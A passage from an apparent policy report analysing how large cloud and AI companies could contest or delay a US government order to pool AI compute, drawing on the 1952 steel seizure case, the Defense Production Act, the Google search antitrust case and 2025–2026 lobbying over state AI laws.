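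A merger of labs might not need a shareholder vote either, because Alphabet and Meta would each contribute a subsidiary or division to the combined lab and the parent companies would not merge. Alphabet's shareholders could argue that the whole business now depends on Google DeepMind's models, which might persuade a court that losing the lab required a vote. Page and Brin would probably decide that vote if they agreed with each other. At Microsoft and Amazon, a vote on a similar transaction would be a real obstacle, and the campaign before it could take months.

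A shareholder vote would therefore do most to slow a transfer of an entire company or nearly all of its assets. For anything smaller, investors would be more likely to sell their shares as soon as they heard about the deal, and the directors would see that reaction long before any vote.

### How the DPA changes a board's choice

The Defense Production Act makes obeying an order much safer for directors than signing a voluntary deal. Section 707, which shields a company from its customers' claims, covers any person who complies with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. That should protect directors as well as the company, although it is uncertain how courts would apply it to a claim for breach of fiduciary duty.

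| Board's decision | What a shareholder could claim | Directors' main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Obey a DPA order | They should have fought it | Section 707 |
| Sign a voluntary deal | They gave away too much or had a conflict | Business judgment rule |
| Sue the government | They wasted money and provoked retaliation | Business judgment rule |
| Knowingly defy a valid order | They broke the law | Almost none |

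A board that had already decided to cooperate would have reason to ask for a formal order. It could negotiate the price, the number of chips and the end date in private, then let the president order what both sides had agreed. The government would avoid a lawsuit from the company, and the directors could better justify their decision to shareholders. Intel's directors had no such order, which is one reason their decision is now before a judge.

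A company may have some legal protection without a formal order. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late after giving priority to military work, often at the informal request of officials. When Eastern Air Lines sued, a federal appeals court held in 1976 that such requests could excuse the delays. That case concerned a broken contract with a customer, so it is less help to directors whose own shareholders accuse them of disloyalty.

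Section 707 would protect only part of a prearranged deal. It covers damages and penalties, so a shareholder could still ask a judge to block a transfer or cancel newly issued stock. It also covers only what results from complying with the order. If the order required Amazon to supply 50,000 chips and its board voluntarily accepted half the usual rent, the directors would have to defend the discount without Section 707's protection.

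## The 1952 steel seizure and what a court could block

If a hyperscaler's board decided to fight, the company would have to persuade a judge to stop the order, preferably within days. The best-known precedent is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills, and the owners got them back after 55 days.

### The lawsuit

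In April 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea, and steelworkers had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. On April 8, hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer appointed each company's president by telegram as operating manager for the United States. The managers kept their jobs and the companies could still pay dividends, but the government could now set the workers' pay.

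The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Their lawyers arrived at a judge's home within half an hour of Truman's broadcast, and Judge Alexander Holtzoff (1952) heard them the next day. They asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that usually lasts a few days or weeks, and Holtzoff refused. He held that the companies had to show both that the seizure was illegal and that it would cause them harm that damages could not repair. He saw no such harm while their own managers were still running the mills, but said the companies could come back if Sawyer replaced those managers.

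Three weeks later another trial judge, David Pine (1952), ruled for the companies. He found no law that authorized the seizure. Holtzoff had worried that an injunction against Sawyer would really be one against the president, but Pine pointed out that courts had often stopped officials from acting without legal authority. The government warned that an injunction would cause a disastrous strike. Pine replied that Congress had provided a procedure for such strikes in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which Truman had not tried. He thought even the strike would do less harm than accepting a claim of unlimited presidential power.

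Pine issued the injunction on April 30, and the D.C. Circuit suspended it 5 to 4 the same day. Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues (1952), in *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co*, relied on sworn statements from the defense secretary and other officials that steel production was vital. The companies might lose money, but the government had conceded that it would owe them compensation. The majority found only that Pine might be wrong and that a mistake in the companies' favor could do more damage than one in the government's favor; they did not find the seizure lawful.

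On May 3 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. It left Sawyer in possession of the mills but barred him from changing the terms of employment before it ruled. The companies and the union had been making progress in talks at the White House that day, but once the government could no longer impose a raise, the companies had little reason to agree to one.

The justices heard arguments on May 12 and 13 and ruled for the companies, 6 to 3, on June 2. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes then in force, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), let the president take property. But the government admitted that it had not met their conditions, and it called the DPA's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome." In 1947, Congress had also rejected a proposal to allow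 seizures in labor disputes.

After the companies won their lawsuit, Truman returned the mills, and the workers struck for 53 days. The companies then settled on essentially the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject, and he described three situations:

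- **Congress has authorized the action.** The president has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. A seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions" in its favor.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight." Jackson expected events to matter more than legal theory here.
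- **The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress.** His power is then "at its lowest ebb." He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had already created procedures for seizing plants that refused compulsory government orders, for condemning property, and for handling strikes that threatened the whole economy, but Truman had used none of them.

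Although the Court ruled 6-3 against Truman, at least four of the nine justices accepted that a president could sometimes act without a statute. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. Justice Tom Clark thought a president had some power to act alone in a grave national emergency, but he voted against Truman because Congress had provided procedures that Truman ignored. A government lawyer defending a seizure of AI compute would surely point to these four justices' views.

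### Seizing data centers without a statute

Suppose the president learns that China is about to overtake the leading American lab. He orders the Commerce Department to seize Amazon's largest data centers for a national project, citing only his powers as commander in chief.

Amazon's best argument would be that Congress has already decided how a president may obtain private facilities. Congress lets him allocate their use under the DPA and seize plants that refuse certain military orders, but it let the DPA's requisition power lapse. A president who went beyond these powers would be in Truman's position. Congress's failure to object afterward would not help him much. Truman lost even though he reported the steel seizure to Congress twice and Congress did nothing.

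The government could answer that Congress did not forbid seizures when it let one seizure power expire, so the order belongs in Jackson's "zone of twilight." It could add that Truman intervened in a domestic labor dispute, whereas this president is responding to a foreign threat. Jackson did want to give presidents wide latitude to use the armed forces against the outside world. But he also wrote, while American troops were fighting in Korea, that a president could not seize property just because the military needed it. A technology race with China would be a weaker justification than that war.

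Amazon would very probably win in the end. A trial judge might well block the transfer within days or weeks, because the government would have so little legal basis for it. An appeals court might lift the block if it believed the officials' account of the emergency. Amazon could also lose the first hearing, as the steel companies did, if its own staff were still running the buildings.

### Allocating compute under the DPA

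An allocation order would be much harder to stop, because the government would claim that Congress had authorized it. A company would have to show that the order went beyond the statute. The company would rely on the major questions doctrine, the principle that courts should not read vast powers into vague laws, and on the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

That case concerned a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the law did not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that Congress would not have handed over such a large power in such vague language. He added that no president before Trump had used the law for tariffs in its half century, and that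 Congress normally limits the size and duration of the tariffs it allows. He also rejected an exception for emergency laws, quoting Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies."

A hyperscaler could use much of this reasoning. Presidents have allocated metals and medical supplies, but none has used the DPA to give one company's data centers to a competitor. The amounts at stake could also be large enough to support the argument. Roberts listed earlier cases in which the Court had refused to find a vast power, including those over a pandemic ban on evictions, with nearly $50 billion at stake, and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. Half of the four companies' compute would rent for almost $100 billion a year.

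At the same rate, 50,000 chips would rent for about $750 million, a weak basis for a challenge under the major questions doctrine. The government would therefore do better in court if it started with small orders and added to them. The companies could ask a judge to consider the orders together, but by the time the total was large enough to help their case, the national project might already be using the chips.

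The tariff ruling is also less useful to the companies than its result suggests. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Three other justices reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The remaining three dissented, and the main dissent argued that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. A company that relied on the doctrine alone would start with three likely votes and need two more. A domestic data center has less to do with foreign affairs than a tariff does, but the government would present the order as part of a contest with China.

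An ordinary reading of the statute would also favor the government more than in the tariff case. The 1977 law in that case never mentions tariffs, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The DPA, by contrast, lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities." As Rozenshtein points out, Congress clearly meant the act to allow some compulsion. A company would therefore do better to challenge the unusual parts of an order, such as making its engineers adapt a rival's software, than to deny that the president can allocate computing time at all.

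The government could weaken its case by trying to avoid the DPA's limits, for example by calling the data centers "facilities" to avoid the findings that the act requires for a "material." In the tariff case, Roberts objected to a reading that freed the president from the limits in other tariff laws. An order that included the findings, an end date and payment would look more like something Congress intended.

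A judge would probably let such an order take effect while the case continued, especially if the company was paid and its staff still ran the cluster. The judge might set conditions, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it froze employment terms. These could forbid the receiving lab to look at the company's models or move chips out of the building. The company would have a better chance of blocking the order entirely if the order forced it to abandon its own frontier training run.

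### Pooling compute under a new law

If Congress passed a law requiring the president to pool AI compute, the companies would lose most of these arguments. Black wrote in 1952 that Congress can authorize the taking of private property for public use. The companies would have to argue that officials had exceeded the new law or that the law itself was unconstitutional.

The companies' best constitutional argument might be that giving chips to a private competitor is not a public use. The government would reply that the project serves national defense and that the Supreme Court has read "public use" broadly. In 2005, the Court let the city of New London, Connecticut, take people's homes for a private redevelopment.

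Jackson observed that when a court strikes down a presidential action that Congress authorized, the ruling usually means the whole federal government lacks the power. Judges would be reluctant to conclude that about a defense program. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, giving considerable weight to Congress's concerns about national security. A pooling order under a new law would almost certainly stay in force during a lawsuit, so the companies' best chance to stop it would be before Congress voted.

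### Why a company would obey first

Rozenshtein expected that if Anthropic had received a formal DPA order in February, it would have complied under protest and immediately asked for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. He credited the prediction to Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer. The main reason to comply is that executives who refused would risk prison based on their lawyers' reading of a law that courts have seldom tested.

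A company can obey an order and still challenge it in court, as the steel companies did. Section 707 of the DPA also protects a company that obeys, so it has little to gain from defiance, provided it can get to court before the order does much damage.

Amazon would have to go to court quickly because an emergency court order usually preserves the situation that exists when the judge rules. On the first day, Amazon's customers would still be using its chips. A month later, a national lab may be training a model on them, and the government could argue that stopping the work would be more disruptive than letting it continue.

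Smooth compliance can also hurt a company's case, because a judge may see a data center running normally under its usual managers and conclude that the company is suffering no irreparable harm. The company would need evidence ready to show which customers it would have to turn away, which training runs would stop and what secrets the new users might see. A cloud provider receiving market rent would struggle to show irreparable harm, since most of its loss would be money. A lab that fell months behind its competitors would have a stronger argument that the damage could not be calculated. In 1952 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the steel companies because it thought their losses would be difficult or impossible to measure.

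### How far judges would defer

In a declared AI emergency, officials would probably give the judge sworn and partly classified statements about Chinese progress or a dangerous new model, and the judge could do little to check them. A very rich company would lose money if the judge wrongly let the order continue, but the consequences could be much worse if the judge wrongly blocked it and the officials were right. The appeals court reasoned this way about steel in 1952, as did the D.C. Circuit in April 2026 when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

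But a declaration of emergency is weak evidence by itself. Dozens of emergencies under the 1977 law used for the tariffs are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. A judge might also ask whether officials had first tried to rent the compute or use a priority order, as Pine asked why Truman had not tried the Taft-Hartley procedure.

The companies would do best to accept the government's facts and dispute the law, because a judge who cannot assess a classified report on Chinese AI can still decide whether Congress authorized the order. The steel companies won without proving that the country could manage without steel. This approach would work well against a seizure that no statute authorized, less well against an allocation order, and hardly at all against an order under a new law.

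### When a win comes too late

The steel case moved unusually fast. Both the steel companies and the government wanted the Supreme Court to take the case immediately, and it ruled 30 days after agreeing to hear it. Even so, the government held the mills for nearly all of the 55 days. The tariff challenge took much longer. Two small businesses won an injunction in 2025, but according to HULR's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the government appealed within days and obtained a stay pending appeal, which suspended the injunction while a higher court reviewed it. The Supreme Court ruled more than ten months after Trump announced the broadest tariffs.

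A delay of 55 days would matter more for AI than it did for steel. The steel companies got back mills that could make the same steel as before. At the end of 2025, half of the four companies' compute was nearly four times what OpenAI was using. If a national project could use all of that half at once, it could do as much computing in 55 days as OpenAI's entire supply could in almost seven months.

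A court could then return the chips, but the company would still have lost time and any customers who had signed with someone else. The court could in theory order the project to delete the model it had trained, but few judges would do that if officials testified that the country's defense depended on the model. The government could therefore keep most of what it had wanted from the order even if it lost the case.

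The government would have the same problem if it lost the first hearing. If a judge blocked the transfer and the appeals court refused to intervene, the project could go without the chips during the crucial months even if the government eventually won. Officials who feared this would have a strong reason to settle before the hearing. At that point, a company with a good legal argument could ask for much better terms than it could a month after handing over its chips.

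## The Google search case and the power to delay

The US search monopoly case against Google is the closest American example of a court ordering a hyperscaler to share valuable assets with its rivals. Google has kept its property while the courts deliberate, so delay has helped it, whereas the steel companies needed a judge to act within days because the government already held their mills. More than six years after the government sued, there is no public sign that any rival has received the search data Google was ordered to share.

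### Six years in court

The Justice Department and a group of states accused Google of illegally protecting its search monopoly, mainly by paying Apple, Mozilla and phone makers to use Google as their default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington has handled the case throughout.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, 2020 | The Justice Department and the first group of states sue |
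| September 2023 | The trial begins |
| August 5, 2024 | Mehta rules that Google broke antitrust law |
| April 22–May 9, 2025 | Mehta hears evidence on remedies |
| September 2, 2025 | Mehta rejects a breakup and orders data sharing |
| December 5, 2025 | Mehta enters the final judgment |
| January 16, 2026 | Google appeals and asks for a partial stay |
| February 3, 2026 | Limits on Google's contracts take effect; the government appeals too |
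| May 7, 2026 | Mehta refuses the stay for the time being |
| October 2026 | Both sides ask the D.C. Circuit to hear arguments as soon as December 9 |

The government's most drastic demand was that Google sell its Chrome browser. It also asked Mehta to ban payments for default placement, require screens where users choose a search engine, and make Google share search data. Mehta refused to order the sale. He wrote that the government had "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome to impose any illegal restraint, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*. He also let Google keep paying for default placement. Alphabet's shares rose more than 6% in after-hours trading.

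The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) limits Google's contracts for default placement to one year and bars Google from making phone makers take its search engine or AI products in order to get its app store. Google must give approved rivals, at marginal cost, a catalogue of the web pages in its index and some of the user data behind two of its models. It must also supply them with search results and advertisements for five years, covering at most 40% of a rival's US queries in the first year and a falling share after that. It does not have to share its algorithms or its trained language models.

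An allocation order would take more from a cloud company than this judgment takes from Google. Google can keep using its data after giving a rival a copy, but a chip in use for one lab's training run is unavailable to other labs.

Only the contract limits are known to have taken effect. In May the government expected rivals to get data and search results no earlier than late fall 2026 or early winter 2027, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026).

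### Where the time went

Almost four of the six years passed before Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law. Discovery, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other, took up much of the first three years. Both sides also hired economists to define the market and measure the harm to competition. Each side had to study the other's reports, question the economists who wrote them and prepare replies. After the ruling, the parties started again on remedies. They began discovery for that stage on September 26, 2024, and by October 21 they were asking Mehta to settle disputes over it (Department of Justice, *Joint Status Report*, 2024).

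The delay also changed the evidence. At the 2023 trial, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the 2025 hearing, tens of millions of people were using them to look things up, and Mehta treated this new competition as a reason for restraint.

The first Trump administration filed the case, the Biden administration tried it, and the second Trump administration argued over remedies. The latest change of president softened the case but did not end it. In March 2025 the Department of Justice's *Revised proposed final judgment* (2025) kept the demand that Google sell Chrome but dropped an earlier demand that it sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

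Google asked for a stay pending appeal of the requirements to share data and supply search results. The news site PYMNTS reported that the company offered to do "everything short of turning over its data" in the meantime. Mehta refused the stay because Google could not yet prove irreparable harm. He wrote that details such as license terms and privacy safeguards were "far from established," according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*.

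The denial of a stay did Google very little harm. The government must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access to the data, so that Google can ask for a stay again, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The longer the preparations take, the more likely the appeals court is to rule before any data is shared. The court usually takes about a year from the notice of appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). But in October the parties were still trying to get a date for arguments, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports, so a ruling by January looks unlikely.

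### A year of technical compliance

The preparations depend on a technical committee of five experts, which helps the government carry out the judgment at Google's expense. Mehta expected it to take a year to set up. He appointed the first three members in January 2026, but they did not start work in earnest until March 30, after months of negotiation over their contracts, confidentiality and legal protection. Several things must then happen before Google hands over user data:

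1. The committee writes a plan for protecting confidential information, and the government approves it.
2. The government, advised by the committee, chooses privacy and security safeguards for the data.
3. Google takes up to six months to build them.
4. Rivals apply, meet the security standards and show that they have a plan to compete.
5. The government and the committee draft a standard license and submit it to Mehta.
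6. The government gives its 45 days' notice.

Some of these steps can happen in parallel, but the parties can dispute each one. On April 2 the government asked for Google's views on security standards and an interview with an employee who knew about them. A month later Google had provided neither. Google also wanted to see confidential information that rivals gave the committee. A DuckDuckGo executive warned that this would expose rivals' business plans, according to Courthouse News' *DOJ takes aim at Google's access to rival data*.

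In August, the lawyers were still settling which jobs committee staff could take afterwards and who would cover their legal risks, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). By late October, Google was telling Mehta that the government's proposed measures went beyond his order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

Google did not cause all of this delay, and careful legal work can take up a year without anyone acting in bad faith. Google answered one of the committee's requests for documents within four days, and the committee had to recruit its own staff and its last two members. May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*, reported that Mehta agreed Google deserved more information about the committee but was wary of a "battle royale."

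### Money and procedure

Google can afford to contest every point. Its lawyers include Donald Verrilli, a former US solicitor general, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. Large companies rarely disclose what they spend on a single case, but the Justice Department's entire Antitrust Division had a budget of $233 million in fiscal 2024, and Alphabet took in that much revenue about every six hours. Renting out half of Alphabet's AI compute would bring in the same amount in a little over two days, so the cost of lawyers would hardly affect its decision to fight.

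Legal procedure probably explains more of the delay than money does. In July 2026 the European Commission also ordered Google to share search data, six months after opening formal proceedings (The News International, *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules*, 2026). The decision takes effect in January 2027 (Davison, *Europe requires Google to share data*, 2026). The Commission did not first have to prove at trial that Google had an illegal monopoly, because the Digital Markets Act already requires the largest search engines to share such data.

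The European route was slower than those dates suggest, since the duty had applied to Google from March 2024, and Google can still challenge the decision in court. Even so, Google got only about a year between the start of proceedings and the compliance deadline, though it had the same legal and financial resources as in the American case. If Congress wanted to pool compute without an emergency, it could write a similar law and avoid most of the delays that protected Google in the United States.

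### Meta and the Pentagon's cloud contract

Meta gained even more from the passage of time. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued it in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial did not start until April 2025, and Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta that November. The FTC had to prove that Meta was still a monopoly, and by then TikTok and YouTube were competing with it for users' time. The agency might have had a better chance at a trial in 2021, when TikTok was smaller. It said it would appeal.

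The government has failed in all three of its recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the third, which concerned Google's advertising technology, the judge ordered changes in Google's conduct instead of a breakup. The Justice Department then wanted Google to open its ad exchange to rivals within six months, while Google wanted twelve, according to Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*. An administration that tried to use antitrust law to separate Google DeepMind from Alphabet would probably wait years and could easily lose.

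Amazon used a lawsuit to delay a government contract. In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon sued the following month, arguing that President Trump's hostility to the company had influenced the choice, and in February 2020 a judge halted the work. In early 2021 the Pentagon told Congress that long litigation might put the project in doubt. That July it canceled the contract, citing changed needs and advances in technology. In 2022 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle won places on the replacement contract.

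A hyperscaler could use the same method if the government built its national project through ordinary contracts. The company could challenge the choice of supplier and hold out for a share, though it could not stop the project altogether. Officials who remembered JEDI might prefer an order under the Defense Production Act or include all four companies from the start.

Unfinished antitrust cases also give the government something to offer. It could drop the FTC's appeal against Meta or settle the pending monopoly case against Amazon. It has less to offer Google, because a settlement with the Justice Department would not bind the states. They have their own appeal in the search case and are asking for a ban on payments for default placement, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

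### When the order takes effect first

In an antitrust case, a company keeps its assets until the government wins, but under an emergency order it would have to hand over its chips while the courts decided whether the order was lawful. Delay helps whoever holds the assets, so several of Google's methods would hurt a company that had already given up its chips.

| Source of delay | Effect in the Google search case | Effect under an emergency order |
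|---|---|---|
| Discovery and expert evidence | Postponed the remedy by years | Postpones the return of the chips |
| Change of president | Softened the government's demands | Helps only if the order outlasts the president |
| Stay pending appeal | Could still stop the data sharing | Helps the government if a judge has blocked the order |
| Disputes over technical compliance | Took up most of 2026 | Still slows the handover |

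A company in this position would want as little discovery as possible, so lawyers who had spent six years slowing down the search case would have to argue for speed. The government would have reason to ask for a full record.

Technical compliance is the main source of delay that would remain. The owner of a cluster would have to move its customers, separate the networks, vet the rival lab's engineers and agree on who pays if a training run fails. The lab would also make demands. If OpenAI had to train a model in Google's data centers, it would want to keep Google's staff away from the model, much as DuckDuckGo wanted to keep its plans from Google. Officials would struggle to tell real difficulties from stalling because the owner's engineers know the cluster best.

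This kind of delay would still be much shorter than it was for Google. According to a May filing published by the Department of Justice (2026), the judgment lets Google "object and be heard by the Court" on any recommendation about what the judgment requires. An allocation order would not have to include that right. Officials could set the terms themselves and threaten to prosecute anyone who willfully disobeyed. Once customers had moved out, the cluster would also raise fewer privacy problems than records of millions of people's searches.

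Handing over a cluster of Nvidia chips would therefore probably take weeks, or a few months if the owner raised every legitimate objection. Handing over TPUs could take longer if the government's chosen lab had never used them. The government could avoid much of this delay by starting with chips that the lab already rented.

A forced merger would leave far more room for delay. The companies would have to value the labs, divide the patents, transfer employment contracts and decide who could use the existing models. Without a new law, officials would need the companies' cooperation at each step.

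### What a month of delay is worth

Half of the four companies' compute would rent for about $8 billion a month at 2025 prices. Each month of delay would be worth nearly that much to the companies if the government offered almost nothing for the compute, and much less if it paid market rent. Each month would also give Alphabet and Meta another month of work for their own labs.

Delay would hurt the project because the world's AI compute is growing so quickly. Suppose an order covers 6.5 million H100-equivalents, which was half of what the four companies owned at the end of 2025 and about a third of the world's AI compute. If the world total triples every year, those chips would make up less than a fifth of it after six months and about a tenth after a year. Officials could avoid this by ordering a share of each company's compute instead of a fixed number of chips, but that would give the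 companies an incentive to build their next data centers abroad.

A delay could also use up a lead over China. In *AI 2027*, pooling raises OpenBrain's compute by a factor of 2.5 when its Chinese rival is two months behind. If, for illustration, the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute, the pooled project would move about 1.6 times as fast, and each month of waiting would lose it 0.6 months of progress at its old pace. A delay of three and a half months would lose about two months of progress, as much as the whole lead. Nobody knows the true relationship between compute and progress, and if it is weaker, a delay would lose less progress.

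The harm from delay would make the threat of it a good bargaining tool before an order was issued. A president who expected three months of arguments over network security might pay full rent, or accept fewer chips, to avoid them. Once the order was in force, stalling would be dangerous for the companies, because officials who believed that the country's lead was shrinking each week would be quick to prosecute executives or send in their own engineers.

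Delay would be safest and most useful if the emergency turned out to be temporary. A shortage of chips might ease, a feared Chinese breakthrough might not arrive, or a new president might lose interest. Meta won partly because the market had changed by the time of the trial. Similarly, a company that kept its chips for a year might find that the government no longer needed them. If AI advanced as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, the national project could be finished within that year.

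## The fight over state AI laws and the limits of lobbying

A company can challenge an order in court only after it is issued. Before then, it can lobby the president not to issue one or Congress not to allow one. The four companies' campaign to stop states from regulating AI is the best test of how well they can do this. They have pursued it since early 2025 with the president's support, and they still do not have the law they want.

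### The 99–1 vote

States began passing AI laws while Congress was still arguing about whether to pass any. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The companies say different rules in every state would slow them down. They want Congress to preempt state AI laws, either by replacing them with a federal standard or by forbidding them.

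In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to keep it. Google had asked the White House in writing in March for federal preemption of state AI laws. Microsoft sent mixed signals, since its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly argued that well-designed regulation could help the field advance.

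Between April and June, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $4.5 million and Google $3.2 million, according to Axios (2025). The companies' filings list AI among many other subjects, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this money went toward the moratorium on state AI laws. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties and child safety groups opposed the moratorium. Its supporters tied it to broadband funding, then offered to shorten it to five years. That compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

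The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. Still, its supporters dropped it with little fear of retaliation from four of the world's richest companies.

The companies did much better in the rest of the bill. It let businesses immediately deduct the full cost of domestic research and new equipment, which is very valuable to companies that buy hundreds of thousands of chips. The industry had lobbied for the research deduction for years, according to *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies. Manufacturers and many other businesses wanted the same tax breaks, so the four companies were not solely responsible for them. Few voters follow the timing of tax deductions, but the debate over the moratorium had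 been simplified to whether states could protect children from AI.

### The price of preemption

Supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill in late 2025 and failed again. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the companies part of what they wanted. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

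An executive order cannot cancel a state law. To block one, the government has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and the state can contest that. A later president can also withdraw the order. The companies therefore still needed Congress to override the state laws.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill. *Senate AI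 bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

The companies would have to give up more for preemption under the Senate draft than under the original 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules. Under the draft, they would escape the state laws in exchange for giving the federal government a veto over their products, which it could use to bargain over other things, including compute.

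Neither draft became law before the election. In late September, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the vote was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats then won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed by early January will expire. After that, preemption will need the support of Democratic leaders, a Republican president's signature and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate.

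### Lobbying by company and quarter

Meta consistently spends more on federal lobbying than its Big Tech peers. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). It had spent almost the same a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and more over the winter (Axios, *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026).

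Estimates of Alphabet's lobbying spending vary widely. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives Google $3.57 million, but Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives Alphabet $5.3 million. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics. For the first quarter, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $2.9 million, while Tech Oversight reproduces Issue One's figure of $4.1 million. Alphabet files some disclosures through subsidiaries, so Issue One probably includes filings that Axios leaves out.

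Federal lobbying, in millions of dollars:

| Quarter | Meta | Amazon | Google (Axios) | Alphabet (Issue One) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 | | under 3.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 | | 2.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 | | 2.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 2.7–3.0 |
| Q3 2026 | 5.9 | under 5.9 | under 5.9 | | under 5.9 |

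These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, from satellites to music licensing, but exclude most trade association spending. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

Lobbying money pays mostly for people. Alphabet had 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta had 86, by Issue One's count. Fortune (2026) reported 88 for Alphabet the previous quarter, so the company was adding them quickly. A company with that many lobbyists can follow dozens of bills at once and suggest wording for clauses that most members of Congress will never read.

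Lobbying costs very little compared with what the companies could lose. By the higher figures, the four spent about $19 million on it in the second quarter, or about $75 million a year. If the government threatened to take half of their AI compute without compensation, and that half would rent for almost $100 billion a year, doubling the lobbying budget would pay for itself by making the order just a tenth of a percentage point less likely. The companies could easily afford to spend ten times as much. They do not, which suggests that they expect little from the extra money, probably because lawmakers have limited time and already know what the companies think.

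Personal access to the president may be worth more than lobbying. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the new White House ballroom, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Mark Zuckerberg has a seat on a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One says the White House stepped in to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Lobbying totals don't include any of this, and a president can withdraw such access at any time.

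### Whose money went into the elections

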